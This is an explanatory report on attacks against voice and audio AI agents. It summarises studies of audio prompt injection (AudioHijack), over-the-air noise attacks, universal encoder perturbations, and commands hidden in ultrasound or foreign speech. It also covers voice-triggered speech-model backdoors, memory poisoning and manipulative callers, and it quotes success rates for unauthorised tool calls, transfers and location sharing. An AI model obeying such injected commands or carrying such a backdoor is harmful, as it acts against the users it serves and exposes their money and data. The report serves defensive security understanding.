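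The result of a false meal order depends on whether the agent or the user places the order. Gemini on an Android phone would stop after adding the unwanted items to the cart. An agent that can also place the order would spend the money, and a restaurant is unlikely to take back a cooked meal. Other goods are easier to return if the owner notices them in time. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) describes a feature that buys a product automatically once it reaches a target price. If a false command set up such a purchase, the money might leave the account weeks later, when nobody would connect it with a sound in the living room. A bank transfer is even harder to reverse, because the recipient may already have moved the money.

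Unlocking a door is the obvious example of a false command's physical effects, but some newer assistants have less control over doors than the ones they replaced. A forum user, ElPell, asked in *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN* why Gemini on a watch would not open a garage door. A Google community specialist replied that Gemini blocks actions that could compromise home security, and that the older Google Assistant still allowed them. The lock maker Nuki also tells customers that they can no longer lock or unlock a door by voice through Google Home since the switch to Gemini, but it attributes this to a technical limitation involving PINs. Google could lift the restriction, and it does not apply to other companies' assistants. A resident can quickly relock the door or turn the heating back down, but cannot undo what happened in the meantime.

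An attacker may also just want the agent to stop working. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) made slight changes to speech recordings so that audio language models kept generating output, much of it meaningless silence. The changes raised the average output of LFM2.5-Audio from 198 to 942 tokens, the small units from which a model builds text or sound, and 87% of trials reached the researchers' limit of 1,024 tokens. For Fun-Audio-Chat, the average rose from 214 to 920 tokens, and 84% of trials reached the limit. Random noise had almost no effect on output length.

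The researchers had white-box access to these open models and gave them the altered files directly, so the experiment does not show that a caller could do the same over a telephone line. Each attack used less than two extra gigabytes of memory, so the main effect is delay. Several such calls at once could still keep genuine customers waiting if their calls run on the same hardware. Wang and colleagues add that long responses also use up energy on a small device, but that researchers have hardly tested these attacks on complete agents. Service returns to normal when a length limit or a timeout ends the response, but by then a customer who was trying to freeze a stolen card may have lost money.

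A false memory can take much longer to have an effect. Suppose a recording makes an agent save an attacker's phone number as the family plumber's. Weeks later, the owner asks for a repair and the agent contacts the attacker. A voice check on that request would not stop this, because the owner did make it. Deleting the stored number is easy once someone finds it, but the owner must also work out which actions relied on it.

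The best evidence for this kind of attack comes from text-based agents. Wang and colleagues describe MINJA, an attack that used ordinary queries to plant malicious records in an agent's memory and later steer its actions, without direct access to the stored data. They found that researchers had rarely tried similar attacks on audio agents. They also warn that an agent may lose track of where a memory came from when it condenses its memories. It could then store a guest's remark as one of the owner's preferences. Amazon deletes Bee's audio after processing it, which protects privacy but leaves the owner no recording to check a suspicious to-do against.

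### Callers who persuade the agent

*Aegis*, published in February 2026, tested agents in jobs where they control money and accounts. Li and colleagues built agents for a bank's call centre, an IT support desk and a logistics dispatcher, each with a database and tools. The bank's agent could, for example, show balances, transfer money, freeze an account and request a higher credit limit. It verified callers by their phone number and the answer to a security question.

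The attacker was GPT-4o, speaking ordinary words through a synthetic voice. It adapted to the agent's replies for up to ten turns and used five personas, including an impatient customer and a caller pretending to work for the company. Li and colleagues tested seven models as agents: two from OpenAI, three from Google's Gemini family and two open Qwen models from Alibaba. Each model faced 250 conversations, divided among five attacker goals: passing the identity check, extracting private data, gaining extra privileges, planting false instructions or records, and tying up the agent with pointless requests.

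The researchers also varied the agent's access to the database. The agent could either read customer records directly or only query them through an intermediate layer, which returned results without showing the records. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates among the seven models.

| Attacker's goal | Agent reads records directly | Agent can only send queries |
|---|---|---|
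| Pass the identity check | 9–18% | 0% |
| Extract private data | 14–28% | 0% |
| Gain extra privileges | 6–28% | 3–15% |
| Plant false instructions or records | 4–19% | 7–15% |
| Waste the agent's time | 37–72% | 45–71% |

The zeros probably occur because software other than the agent compares the security answers, and a caller can't persuade that software. By contrast, an agent that can read a customer's record may see the correct answer, and a persistent caller can try to talk it into revealing data or accepting a wrong answer.

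Restricting access was much less effective against the attackers' other goals. Attempts to plant false instructions succeeded more often against all five OpenAI and Gemini models, and less often only against the two Qwen models. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the models' general tendency to comply. An unauthorised caller can exploit that tendency without seeing any records, by making a request that sounds like normal business.

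Some features of the test may have inflated the rates. The bank agent's instructions told it never to refuse to help or send customers elsewhere for banking information, which a cautious bank would probably not write. GPT-4o also judged from transcripts whether the agent had complied. *VAmoS Bench* showed that a transcript is poor evidence of what an agent did, so it is unclear how many of these successes changed an account. Small differences between models deserve little weight. GPT-4o's rate for the identity check was 10.4%, which is impossible with the stated 50 conversations per goal.

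Human attackers, however, got past the identity check more often than the automated caller did. Changing the persona or apparent gender of the voice shifted the results by only a few percentage points. The two Qwen models were generally the easiest to manipulate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the hardest, but all seven models are old by the standards of late 2026. The effect of database access will probably persist in newer models, because it depends on what the software allows and not on how easy a particular model is to manipulate.

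### A transcript that contains more than the user said

The agents in *Aegis* had a reason to doubt the caller, but in *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), the speaker is the genuine user and the speech recognition is at fault. The attacker, who could be an insider at the company that supplies the speech model, tampers with the model before the victim installs it. The compromised model works normally for most people, but when it hears the victim, it produces output the attacker chose. This is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only in the presence of a trigger, and here the trigger is the victim's natural voice. The attacker doesn't have to play any sound or be near the microphone.

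For their main experiments, Krčo and colleagues targeted the voice of the actor Judi Dench, using two minutes of real recordings supplemented with synthetic speech. They trained two speech models to transcribe her words and then add an instruction to transfer $5,000. When tested on recordings of her not used in training, OpenAI's Whisper-medium added the instruction to 93.2% of transcripts and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B to 77.4%. For recordings of other people, the rates were 1.7% and 3.3%.

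The researchers then gave the altered transcripts to four unmodified agents that could make payments in a simulated bank. Software checked whether the transfer took place. The table shows the share of altered transcripts that led to a harmful transfer.

| Agent | Transcripts from Whisper-medium | Transcripts from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |
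| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |

These figures count only the transcripts that contain the added instruction, so the risk for any one request is lower. It would be about 77% (0.932 × 0.823) with Whisper and Claude Opus, and about 38% with Qwen and Claude Haiku. GPT-4o's result with Whisper varied widely between the three training runs, so its higher result with Qwen's transcripts may not mean much.

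The agent cannot notice the tampering because it receives a single block of text as the user's request. Nothing in the text separates the words Dench spoke from those the speech model added, and the agent does not receive the voice that triggered the addition. An agent can treat a malicious instruction in an email or on a web page as coming from someone else, but this instruction appears to come from the user it is supposed to obey. The agent may still find the request odd, and in many trials no transfer took place. But people do sometimes want to send $5,000, and the transcript alone cannot show that this user did not ask for it.

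Krčo and colleagues also tested a subtler change, in which the speech model added or removed a "not". The change succeeded in 35% of the recordings where it was grammatically possible. This could be especially damaging in a meeting summary or an agent's memory, where a decision against a payment might become a decision for it, with no extra sentence to arouse suspicion. A careful developer might notice the tampering, because it also raised the model's word error rate on one set of ordinary recordings from 6.7% to 19.7%.

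The attack also has limits. In a simpler test, the compromised Whisper model replaced 90% of Dench's transcripts with a fixed phrase, but for four other actors the rate was only 50% to 68%. When the researchers reduced Dench's recordings to telephone quality, the rate fell to 53% and varied greatly between training runs, so the attack may be less dependable in a call centre. Further training on clean speech almost eliminated the backdoor from Whisper, leaving a success rate of at most 2.3% for the two actors tested. Such training worked less reliably on the Qwen model, where one set of clean recordings reduced the average rate only from about 46% to 32%. Organisations are therefore most at risk if they take a speech model from a compromised source and use it without further training.

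### Demonstrations, accidents and confirmed harm

Public records of AI incidents do not always separate attacks on real victims from researchers' demonstrations. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. One entry, *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants*, describes how researchers from China and Singapore hid signals in podcasts, videos or music. The monitor's AI-generated explanation classifies the demonstration as an incident because the harm is "realized or highly plausible", but the entry does not identify anyone who lost data or money. Counting entries like this one as real attacks would overstate the number of attacks.

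The accidental activations between 2014 and 2017 happened in people's homes but caused little harm. Similar accidents could do more harm today, because a television can now set off an assistant that books rides and buys groceries. Zhang, Hu and Sun found that audio language models rarely stay silent when a bystander speaks, which suggests that developers have not solved the underlying problem.

The strongest evidence of malicious harm would include the recording, the tool call that followed and some link to the person who made the sound. An unexplained purchase alone would not be enough. Most owners have only a list of past requests, in which a false command looks like a genuine one, and they would probably assume that the assistant had misheard them. The volume of ordinary use also makes attacks harder to find. At an invented rate of one in a million, about 2,600 of the smart-home actions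 in Japan each year would be malicious, scattered among far more accidental errors.

A lack of reports would therefore be weak evidence that nobody attacks individual households. It would be stronger evidence that there had been no mass attack with visible effects. After the San Diego dollhouse broadcast in 2017, viewers complained about the same thing at the same time, and the cause was easy to find. A popular video that made thousands of speakers order the same product would leave a similar pattern in the retailer's records. But if the video made agents disclose a calendar or store a false phone number, the owners might not notice a problem until much later.

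## Recordings that make an agent act, 2025 and 2026

A command hidden in a popular video can reach an agent without being played near a smart speaker, because a user may give the agent the video and ask for a summary. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that a slightly altered recording can make an audio language model ignore such a request. If the model has tools, it may search the web, download a file or send an email instead.

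### The user becomes the victim

Earlier attacks on audio language models were mostly jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a crime. The user might speak a deceptive request, or distort a harmful one until the model's safeguards no longer catch it. Because the user is the attacker, they control everything the model receives and have little reason to hide the attack. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues note that the wider harm from jailbreaks is debatable, because usually only the attacker sees the result (*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, 2026).

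In audio prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider and the user is the victim. Chen and colleagues describe three routes for the attack. The user could upload an altered recording. Someone in an online meeting could send a malicious sound through their own audio feed while an AI assistant takes notes. Some agents that people run themselves, such as OpenClaw, also automatically fetch audio from web pages and messages, so the user may not know that the agent has processed a malicious file.

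Using a recording to make an agent act is harder than a jailbreak for two reasons. The attacker can't see or change the user's request, so one recording has to work whether the user wants a transcript, a translation or the name of a song. The user may also listen to the recording, so the alteration must not attract attention.

Jailbreak safeguards offer little protection against these recordings, because the agent's response doesn't have to break any content rule. Sending an email, for example, is normal for an agent and is harmful here only because the user didn't ask for it.

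### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. In a banking program, for example, an odd name in the recipient field doesn't change the fixed procedure for making a transfer. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the material to work on as one sequence, with no such barrier between them, and predicts its response from all of it. Training can teach a model to give more weight to the user's request than to a sentence in a document, which makes the right response more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

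Instructions are even harder to distinguish from material in audio. The model should follow what a user says in a voice conversation, but treat the speech in an uploaded meeting recording as material. Sometimes one piece of audio contains both, for example when a user asks a question aloud and then plays a clip. An audio language model processes all of this with the same encoder, the component that turns sound into a numerical form, and the language model then has to infer from context which parts are instructions.

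The simplest attack would be to mix a spoken order into the video, but the user could hear it, and some models don't follow spoken instructions at all. Chen and colleagues developed AudioHijack, which alters the sound so that the model's most likely response starts with text the attacker chose. The recording contains no hidden spoken sentence. A language model builds on what it has already written, so once it has announced a web search or started a tool call, it tends to continue. The model treats the attacker's text as if it reflected the user's wishes.

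The attack also has to work with requests that the attacker never saw. The researchers examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its input. In failed attempts, the user's request drew most of the attention away from the altered sound. They therefore prepared each recording with many requests and favoured versions in which the altered sound drew more attention. On Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, recordings prepared with a single request succeeded with 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the goal and the method. Preparing them with many requests raised this to at least 77%.

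### What AudioHijack made the models do

Eugene Bagdasarian and three colleagues embedded instructions in audio in 2023, but Chen and colleagues describe that work as a few demonstrations on two models, with audible changes. In November 2025, Hou, He and colleagues published a broader study, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*. AudioHijack, which Chen and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, added hard-to-notice changes and tests of tool use.

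They tested 13 open models, with between two and nine billion parameters, for six kinds of misbehaviour:

- claiming to be unable to process audio
- refusing the user's request
- giving false information
- presenting a malicious link
- adopting a different persona
- using tools without authorisation

For each intended response, the researchers altered a 15-second recording using 100 user requests, then tested it with 100 others. They ran 13,000 trials for the five kinds of misbehaviour that don't involve tools. They used three language models to judge whether each response showed the intended behaviour. The average success rates for the five kinds ranged from 84% to 94%.

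SpeechGPT was the only model that mostly resisted, with attack success rates between 15% and 42%. It represents all sound with 1,000 distinct units, compared with more than 16,300 in two similar models, which probably leaves an attacker fewer ways to steer it. But a coarser representation may lose details that the model needs for ordinary speech. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes stated the false information and then corrected it.

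Only three of the models could use tools. The researchers gave them web search, file download, a calendar and email. They tried two versions of the web search and file download attacks, one to make the model produce the tool call directly and one to make it announce the action in a sentence first. The table gives the lower and higher success rates of the two versions. The calendar attack had only the version with the announcement.

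| False command | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| Look up the calendar, then send an email | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The average across three models is 79% for the calendar attack and 96% for the better version of the web search. Chen and colleagues report these figures as the range for the whole study, although they don't cover all 13 models. The direct version usually worked better. The researchers suggest that intensive training on structured output has made these models too likely to produce tool calls.

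An attacker may be able to alter only a small part of a meeting or podcast. To test such an attack, the researchers placed an altered 15-second segment in longer recordings and tried to make Gemma-3n, the smallest model, claim that it couldn't process audio. Success fell from 97% in a one-minute recording to 58% in a ten-minute one, but doubling the segment to 30 seconds raised success in the ten-minute recording to 89%. The test didn't involve tool calls, which require more precise output than a refusal.

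### A calendar lookup followed by an email

The attack on the calendar needed two tool calls, because the agent first had to read the user's upcoming events and then email them to the attacker. For Voxtral-Mini, the success rate is the product of three factors:

0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.59

The first factor is the share of trials in which the model called the tools. The second is the share of those calls that had correct syntax, so that other software could read them. The third is the share of the readable calls that ran successfully with the right tool name and details, such as the recipient. The factors multiply because each counts only the cases that passed the previous stage. Of 100 trials, about 63 would lead to tool calls, 61 would lead to calls with correct syntax, and 59 would do what the attacker wanted.

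The attacker's text appeared in Voxtral-Mini's output in 89% of trials, but only 63% led to the tool calls. In the failures, the researchers often found a prompt for the user to confirm before the email was sent. Someone who had only wanted a transcript would probably find that prompt strange. No human took part, so the experiment didn't measure how many users would have agreed without reading it.

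For Ultravox-v5, the factors were 0.96, 1.00 and 0.99, so it almost never stopped to ask. Voxtral-Mini tended to ask, but the software that ran the tools did not require it to, so there was no guarantee that it would ask every time. The researchers used placeholder addresses, and no personal data reached an outsider.

### Three commercial agents

Chen and colleagues attacked the commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI, with recordings that had already worked on models running on the researchers' own computers. The table gives the success rates.

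| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral-Mini | Mistral Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot process audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Gives false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Presents a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts another persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers selected 50 trials that had already succeeded on a local model, so these rates don't describe altered recordings in general. The 58% for Microsoft means that about four in ten of the tool attacks that worked locally failed on the commercial service. The selection is only partly realistic. A real attacker would also discard recordings that failed locally, but couldn't choose the user request that each trial paired with a recording. The samples are also too small for the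 difference between 58% and 65% to mean much.

The results for Microsoft's agent and Voxtral-Mini show transfer between versions of the same model. Voxtral-Small shares its audio encoder with Voxtral-Mini but has a different language model, about eight times as large. Every rate was lower on Voxtral-Small, and the rate for malicious links fell to 14%, perhaps because a link works only if every character is right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that transfer between unrelated model families remains weak.

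These agents were also simpler than a finished product. The researchers supplied the audio through the companies' programming interfaces and defined the tools themselves, rather than attacking a phone, a smart speaker or a complete app. In a complete product, other software might block a tool call or ask the user about it, but the model may also be connected to more valuable tools.

The researchers reported the weaknesses to Microsoft and Mistral, with examples of working attacks. *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), AI Nexus Daily's copy of an IEEE Spectrum article, includes Microsoft's reply. Microsoft thanked the researchers and said they had tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that applications often surround a model with other software, and that Microsoft offers developers tools and guidance for extra protection. Mistral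 had not replied by publication.

Microsoft described the test accurately, but in its reply it left much of the protection to developers who build on the model and didn't mention changing the model itself. A developer who connects the model to email without extra checks would have a system close to the one the researchers tested. Simple defences within the model did little against AudioHijack, although a detector that examined the model's attention worked much better.

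### A faint echo, not ultrasound

Several news reports confused AudioHijack with the older ultrasound attacks. Christian's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* described the sounds as inaudible. AInauten's summary of the story, under the same title, called them "inaudible ultrasonic sounds" and recommended firmware updates and tighter microphone permissions. CyberInsider also used "inaudible" in its headline, but its article more accurately called the changes "nearly imperceptible".

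AudioHijack's signal is within the range of human hearing. The method alters the recording so that the changes resemble the natural echo of a room. Many speech models could not receive ultrasound from a file anyway. Sadasivan and colleagues, for example, gave Qwen2-Audio, one of the 13 models, audio sampled 16,000 times per second, which can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz, a pitch most people hear easily.

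The mistake matters because AudioHijack exploits the model rather than the microphone. Better microphones or a high-frequency filter would stop DolphinAttack, which uses ultrasound to exploit the microphone, but not an altered audio file. Restricting the agent's microphone access wouldn't help either if the user uploads the recording.

It is less clear how often a person would notice the echo. The changes were about 29 to 30 decibels quieter than the recording, close to the 31 decibels that Carlini and Wagner reported in 2018. But Chen and colleagues compared each altered recording with a version that had natural echo added, so their figure leaves out the echo itself. They also measured sound quality only with software, not with human listeners. Listeners might well notice that the recording sounds as if it was made in a slightly different room, but they would have little reason to suspect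 an attack, since ordinary recordings vary in the same way.

Some reports also overstated what AudioHijack could do. In the published experiments, the model received the recording as a file. A sound from a loudspeaker would still have to work after passing through the room and the microphone, and Sadasivan and colleagues tested this separately. The Independent's *Inaudible background sounds in videos could be used to hack smart speakers* (2026) warned that criminals could use the sounds to get personal information from these devices, and Christian imagined a video in the background that gives hackers access to private photos and bank accounts.

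### Playing the sound through the air

*Attacker's Noise* (Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland, March 2026) used a few seconds of specially made background noise to try to make Qwen2-Audio output a wake phrase, an instruction to delete calendar events or an instruction to send money. The researchers had white-box access to the model. When they supplied the noise as a file, with no user request alongside it, the attack worked in all ten attempts in each of 12 test conditions.

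The researchers then played the noise from a laptop, recorded it with a phone and gave the recording to the model. Noise prepared only for use as a file never worked, much as Carlini and colleagues had found with their white-box commands in 2016. Sadasivan and colleagues made the noise more robust to the changes that a loudspeaker, room and microphone introduce. The success rate rose to 70% with one form of preparation and to 100% with the most thorough.

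That 100% means ten out of ten outputs from one pair of devices, and the researchers don't report the distance between the devices. They also used the louder of the two noise levels they had tried with files for the test through the air. So it is unclear how well the attack would work across a room, or whether people there would find the noise suspicious.

An attempt counted as successful if the attacker's text appeared in the output. Qwen2-Audio had no tools here, so it couldn't delete an event or send money. The researchers acknowledge that they left out separate wake-word detection and password checks for payments, which a real assistant might have. AudioHijack included tools and a competing user request but no loudspeaker. Neither team published a test in which sound played across a room caused a tool call, though Chen told IEEE Spectrum that newer, unpublished work had put malicious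 audio into a live voice chat.

When Sadasivan and colleagues added an instruction to ignore background noise, the attack still produced the wake phrase every time. After the noise had passed through the air, the attack failed whenever they changed the recording's sample rate or compressed it with a neural codec, a network that encodes sound in very little data. Noise reduction stopped the attack only when applied at full strength. They tested these measures only against the wake phrase.

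An ordinary phone call or video service might therefore disrupt such an attack by accident. Bagdasarian, now at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, said in the IEEE Spectrum article that compression and other processing could likewise degrade AudioHijack's signal. But an attacker who knows what processing to expect can prepare for it. Shifts in timing, for example, had defeated Sadasivan and colleagues' noise until they took such shifts into account.

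They also used noise to make Qwen2-Audio misunderstand people. With the louder noise, supplied as a file, its transcripts of other people's speech had a word error rate of 55% compared with transcripts of the clean recordings. Random noise of similar strength produced a rate of 21%. This would make a voice agent unreliable but wouldn't give the attacker control over it.

### Attacking only the audio encoder

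To prepare their sounds, Chen et al. and Sadasivan et al. needed access to the whole model or a close relative of it. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) describes an attack that needs access only to the encoder. This matters because a company may keep its language model secret but take the encoder from an open model such as OpenAI's Whisper. Ziv et al. tested the attack on Qwen2-Audio, which uses a Whisper encoder.

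Sound reaches the language model only through the encoder. If an attacker can alter a harmless recording so that the encoder's output resembles its output for a spoken command, the language model receives roughly the same input as if someone had said the command. Ziv and colleagues looked for a universal disturbance, a fixed sound that has this effect when added to almost any recording. They needed a separate sound for each command, but could then add it to other recordings without further work.

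They prepared the disturbances on one collection of read speech and tested them on 1,000 recordings from each of three other collections. The table shows how often Qwen2-Audio's transcript exactly matched the intended command, ignoring differences such as punctuation. For the wake phrase, they also accepted common alternative spellings.

| Intended command | Requests with varied accents | Read speech | One-second keywords | Average |
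|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake phrase | 78.1% | 79.4% | 61.0% | 72.8% |
| Unlock a door | 97.7% | 94.5% | 85.5% | 92.6% |
| Announce that it will delete data | 92.0% | 89.0% | 93.6% | 91.5% |

Random noise at the same maximum level never produced any of the commands. The attack was least successful at producing the wake phrase with the one-second recordings, which left little time for the disturbance to take effect. Preparing an attack on the encoder alone took about a quarter of the time and half the memory needed to prepare one on the whole model.

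Ziv and colleagues conclude that safety measures in or after the language model are insufficient against this attack. Their experiment supports only part of that conclusion. The model transcribed a command that nobody had spoken, which is a serious recognition failure, but the experiment did not test whether it would refuse the command or carry it out. A permission check on the door lock would work the same way whether a person or the disturbance produced the command. The conclusion is more convincing for safeguards that rely on the language model to detect the attack, because the model receives false commands in the same form as real ones.

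They also supplied all the audio as files and tested only one model, so the experiment doesn't show that one disturbance would work on several products that share an encoder. The best evidence on that point is AudioHijack's result for Voxtral-Small, where recordings made for a smaller model with the same encoder but a different language model still caused tool misuse in 41% of the selected trials. But the researchers prepared those recordings using the whole smaller model, so the encoder may not explain all of the transfer.

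Chen told IEEE Spectrum that proprietary models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are much harder to attack because little is public about how they work. He added that such models often contain open components, including audio encoders, and that his team was investigating whether these make the models vulnerable. That may depend on how much a company has changed the encoder since copying it. Further training could change the encoder's responses enough that a ready-made disturbance no longer works, but none of these experiments measured how much training that would take.

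## False commands during live conversation, 2026

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested black-box attacks, which require no knowledge of how a model works, on 11 models, including several from Google and one from OpenAI. The attacker plays a sound while someone is talking to the model. This adds a false command to the user's own speech, so the agent receives both at once. AudioHijack, by contrast, alters a recording before the agent receives it.

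An attacker who plays a false command during a live conversation needs neither the wake phrase nor a sample of the owner's voice, because the agent is already awake and waiting for an instruction. But the agent has to recognise the command over the speech of a user who is usually closer to the microphone. Liu and colleagues adjusted the loudness and speed of the false commands to make them easier to recognise. They also began each one with a short phrase suggesting that the agent's task had changed. Average success ranged from 20% to 61% across the six phrases they used, so the attack depends on how the model interprets the words as well as on whether it can recognise them.

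### Ten ways to hide a command

The researchers assembled 200 pairs of instructions, each consisting of an ordinary request and a false command. The pairs covered eight scenarios: smart homes, finance, media, software development, privacy, navigation, office work and system settings. Synthetic voices spoke both instructions, and the researchers disguised the false command in ten ways. The models could call more than 50 simulated tools. Another model, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, compared each response with one given without an attack and helped determine which instruction the agent had followed.

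On average, the agents followed 49% of the false commands. The table gives the attack success rate for each disguise, with about 200 trials per model.

| Disguise | What a person nearby would notice | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech carried on ultrasound | Little or nothing | 82% | 65–92% |
| Very high frequencies | Little or nothing | 71% | 44–87% |
| Pulses | Unclear sound | 76% | 41–91% |
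| Noise texture | Unclear sound | 49% | 10–74% |
| Scrambled frequencies | Unclear sound | 33% | 4–66% |
| Inverted frequencies | Unclear sound | 8% | 2–26% |
| Whispering | Unclear sound | 6% | 1–16% |
| Foreign language | Speech they may not understand | 72% | 46–93% |
| Dialect | Speech they may not understand | 56% | 25–72% |
| Changed speed | Speech that is hard to follow | 42% | 10–79% |

The foreign-language result is perhaps the most worrying, because the attacker needs no special signal. A model that understands many languages will recognise a command in a language its owner doesn't speak. Somebody else in the room might understand the command, but an attacker may know the household well enough to choose a language that nobody there speaks.

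These rates describe tool calls in a simulation. Few real products would allow some of the simulated actions, such as corrupting all of a user's media files. Others, such as switching off a burglar alarm or forwarding text messages, are more realistic. Liu and colleagues warn that a recorded tool call doesn't prove that a real product would carry out the action. They also acknowledge that Qwen-Max may have misjudged some responses. Qwen-Max comes from the same company as four of the models it assessed.

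### The capability paradox

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed the fewest false commands, and Gemini 3 Pro followed the most. Gemini 3 Pro was also much better at ordinary requests. Liu and colleagues call this pattern a "capability paradox". The next table ranks all 11 models by how many ordinary requests they completed when not under attack.

| Model | Requests completed, no attack | Requests completed, under attack | False commands followed |
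|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 94% | 35% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 41% | 69% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 88% | 20% | 53% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 83% | 29% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 37% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82% | 26% | 56% |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 80% | 26% | 56% |
| MiMo-Audio | 67% | 13% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 23% | 51% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 62% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42% | 10% | 27% |

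Flash-Lite's attack success rate of 27% is weak evidence of security, because an agent that ignored all speech would score zero. Flash-Lite completed only 42% of ordinary requests. Under attack it completed 10%, compared with 41% for Gemini 3 Pro, so the apparently safer model was also less useful.

Poor speech recognition explains much, but not all, of Flash-Lite's result. The model rarely followed commands with scrambled frequencies or changed speed, which are hard to make out. But it followed 65% of the ultrasonic commands and 63% of the foreign ones, both higher than the rate at which it followed ordinary requests without an attack. It could therefore act on a stranger's command when it recognised the words. An attacker can choose the disguise, so a model's highest rate is a better guide to its security than its average. Comparing highest rates instead of averages shrinks the gap between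 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro from 42 percentage points to about 28.

Under attack, Gemini 3 Pro's rates of following the attacker and following the user add up to 110%. At least a tenth of the trials must therefore have been counted as both, even though Liu and colleagues define a successful attack as one in which the agent follows the attacker instead of the user. This may be a labelling problem. If the agent really did both, users are least likely to notice these attacks, because they also get what they asked for.

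Eleven models are too few to establish the paradox as a general rule. Across all 11, the correlation between completing ordinary requests and following false commands is about 0.79, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Without the two models that were worst at ordinary requests, it falls to about 0.41, which could easily be due to chance with only nine models. The models are also not independent, since four belong to the Gemini family. Qwen-Omni-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Omni may be closely related too, because they have identical success rates for four of the ten disguises. Qwen3-Omni-Flash is a clear exception, since it was the best at ordinary requests but followed fewer false commands than seven other models.

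An earlier, even smaller comparison had a similar result. Hou and colleagues found in 2025 that, among five models, those better at following instructions were generally worse at resisting injected audio. Models that did better on a test of refusing harmful requests resisted it more. If that second pattern holds, training could make a capable model harder to attack, and the paradox would reflect how companies have trained their models so far.

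A model can recognize speech accurately and still act on instructions it should ignore. In *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026) tested models on smart-glasses recordings of people talking to each other. Qwen2-Audio made a tool call in response to 41% of this side talk and Qwen2.5-Omni to 34%, although nobody was attacking the models. They also cite a test of 17 text-based models, which found that the ability to hold back from acting was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks.

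*MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of conversations with several speakers, rewards models for recovering facts that appear only in overlapping background speech. Developers have good reason to improve this skill because it would help an assistant in a meeting, but it would make hidden commands easier for the model to pick out. The test also requires models to remember which speaker supplied each fact, which an agent would need to do to reject a stranger's command.

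### From files to a real phone

Liu and colleagues also played the attacks through the air. With the source half a metre from the device, the average success rate fell from 69% when the sound came from in front to 28% when it came from the side. Some combinations of model and disguise still reached about 50% from the side, so the attacker doesn't always need to aim carefully.

Distance weakened the inaudible commands most and affected foreign speech less. Three additional models followed foreign commands in 10 of 12 tests at two to five metres. One model failed at three metres but succeeded at four and five, which suggests that chance played a large part. The tests have only one reported outcome for each model and distance, so they show that the attack can work across a room but not how reliably.

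A listening study used a smartphone with Doubao, an assistant that can operate apps, made by the Chinese company ByteDance. Twenty volunteers asked it to check the weather and plan a route while the researchers played false commands. The volunteers did not know when an attack would come or what type it would be. Each person completed ten trials for each of the three broad kinds of disguise, which gave 600 judgements.

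Inaudible commands succeeded in roughly 60% of trials, and few volunteers noticed them. Pulses and similar sounds also worked well, but volunteers often noticed something odd. When the commands used dialects or other confusing speech, volunteers tended to notice a voice but not understand what it was saying. In a café, they might reasonably assume it was another customer talking.

All the volunteers came from the researchers' own laboratory, were between 20 and 40 years old and had passed a hearing test. They may have been harder to fool than the public, since younger people hear high frequencies better and colleagues may have known about the research. But each volunteer made the same request 30 times, and may have become bored and stopped listening for oddities. The 600 judgements also came from only 20 people, so they are weaker evidence about the public than judgements from 600 separate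 listeners would be.

The most concrete demonstration was an attack on the same type of phone in an office. While a user asked Doubao about the weather and a route, a barely perceptible command told it to share the user's live location. The phone opened a map app, started location sharing and texted the attacker the link. The phone was a commercial product running real apps, and the attacker had no access to its software. Like the calendar and email attack in the AudioHijack study, this attack completed two linked actions, but its command travelled through the air.

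The attack is still one documented case, without a success rate of its own. The paper's description is also inconsistent. The text places the attack in a noisy office and describes a high-frequency command, while the accompanying figure lists a quiet office and the DolphinAttack method. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the Doubao and Qwen teams, among others, but do not claim that either team confirmed or fixed the problem.

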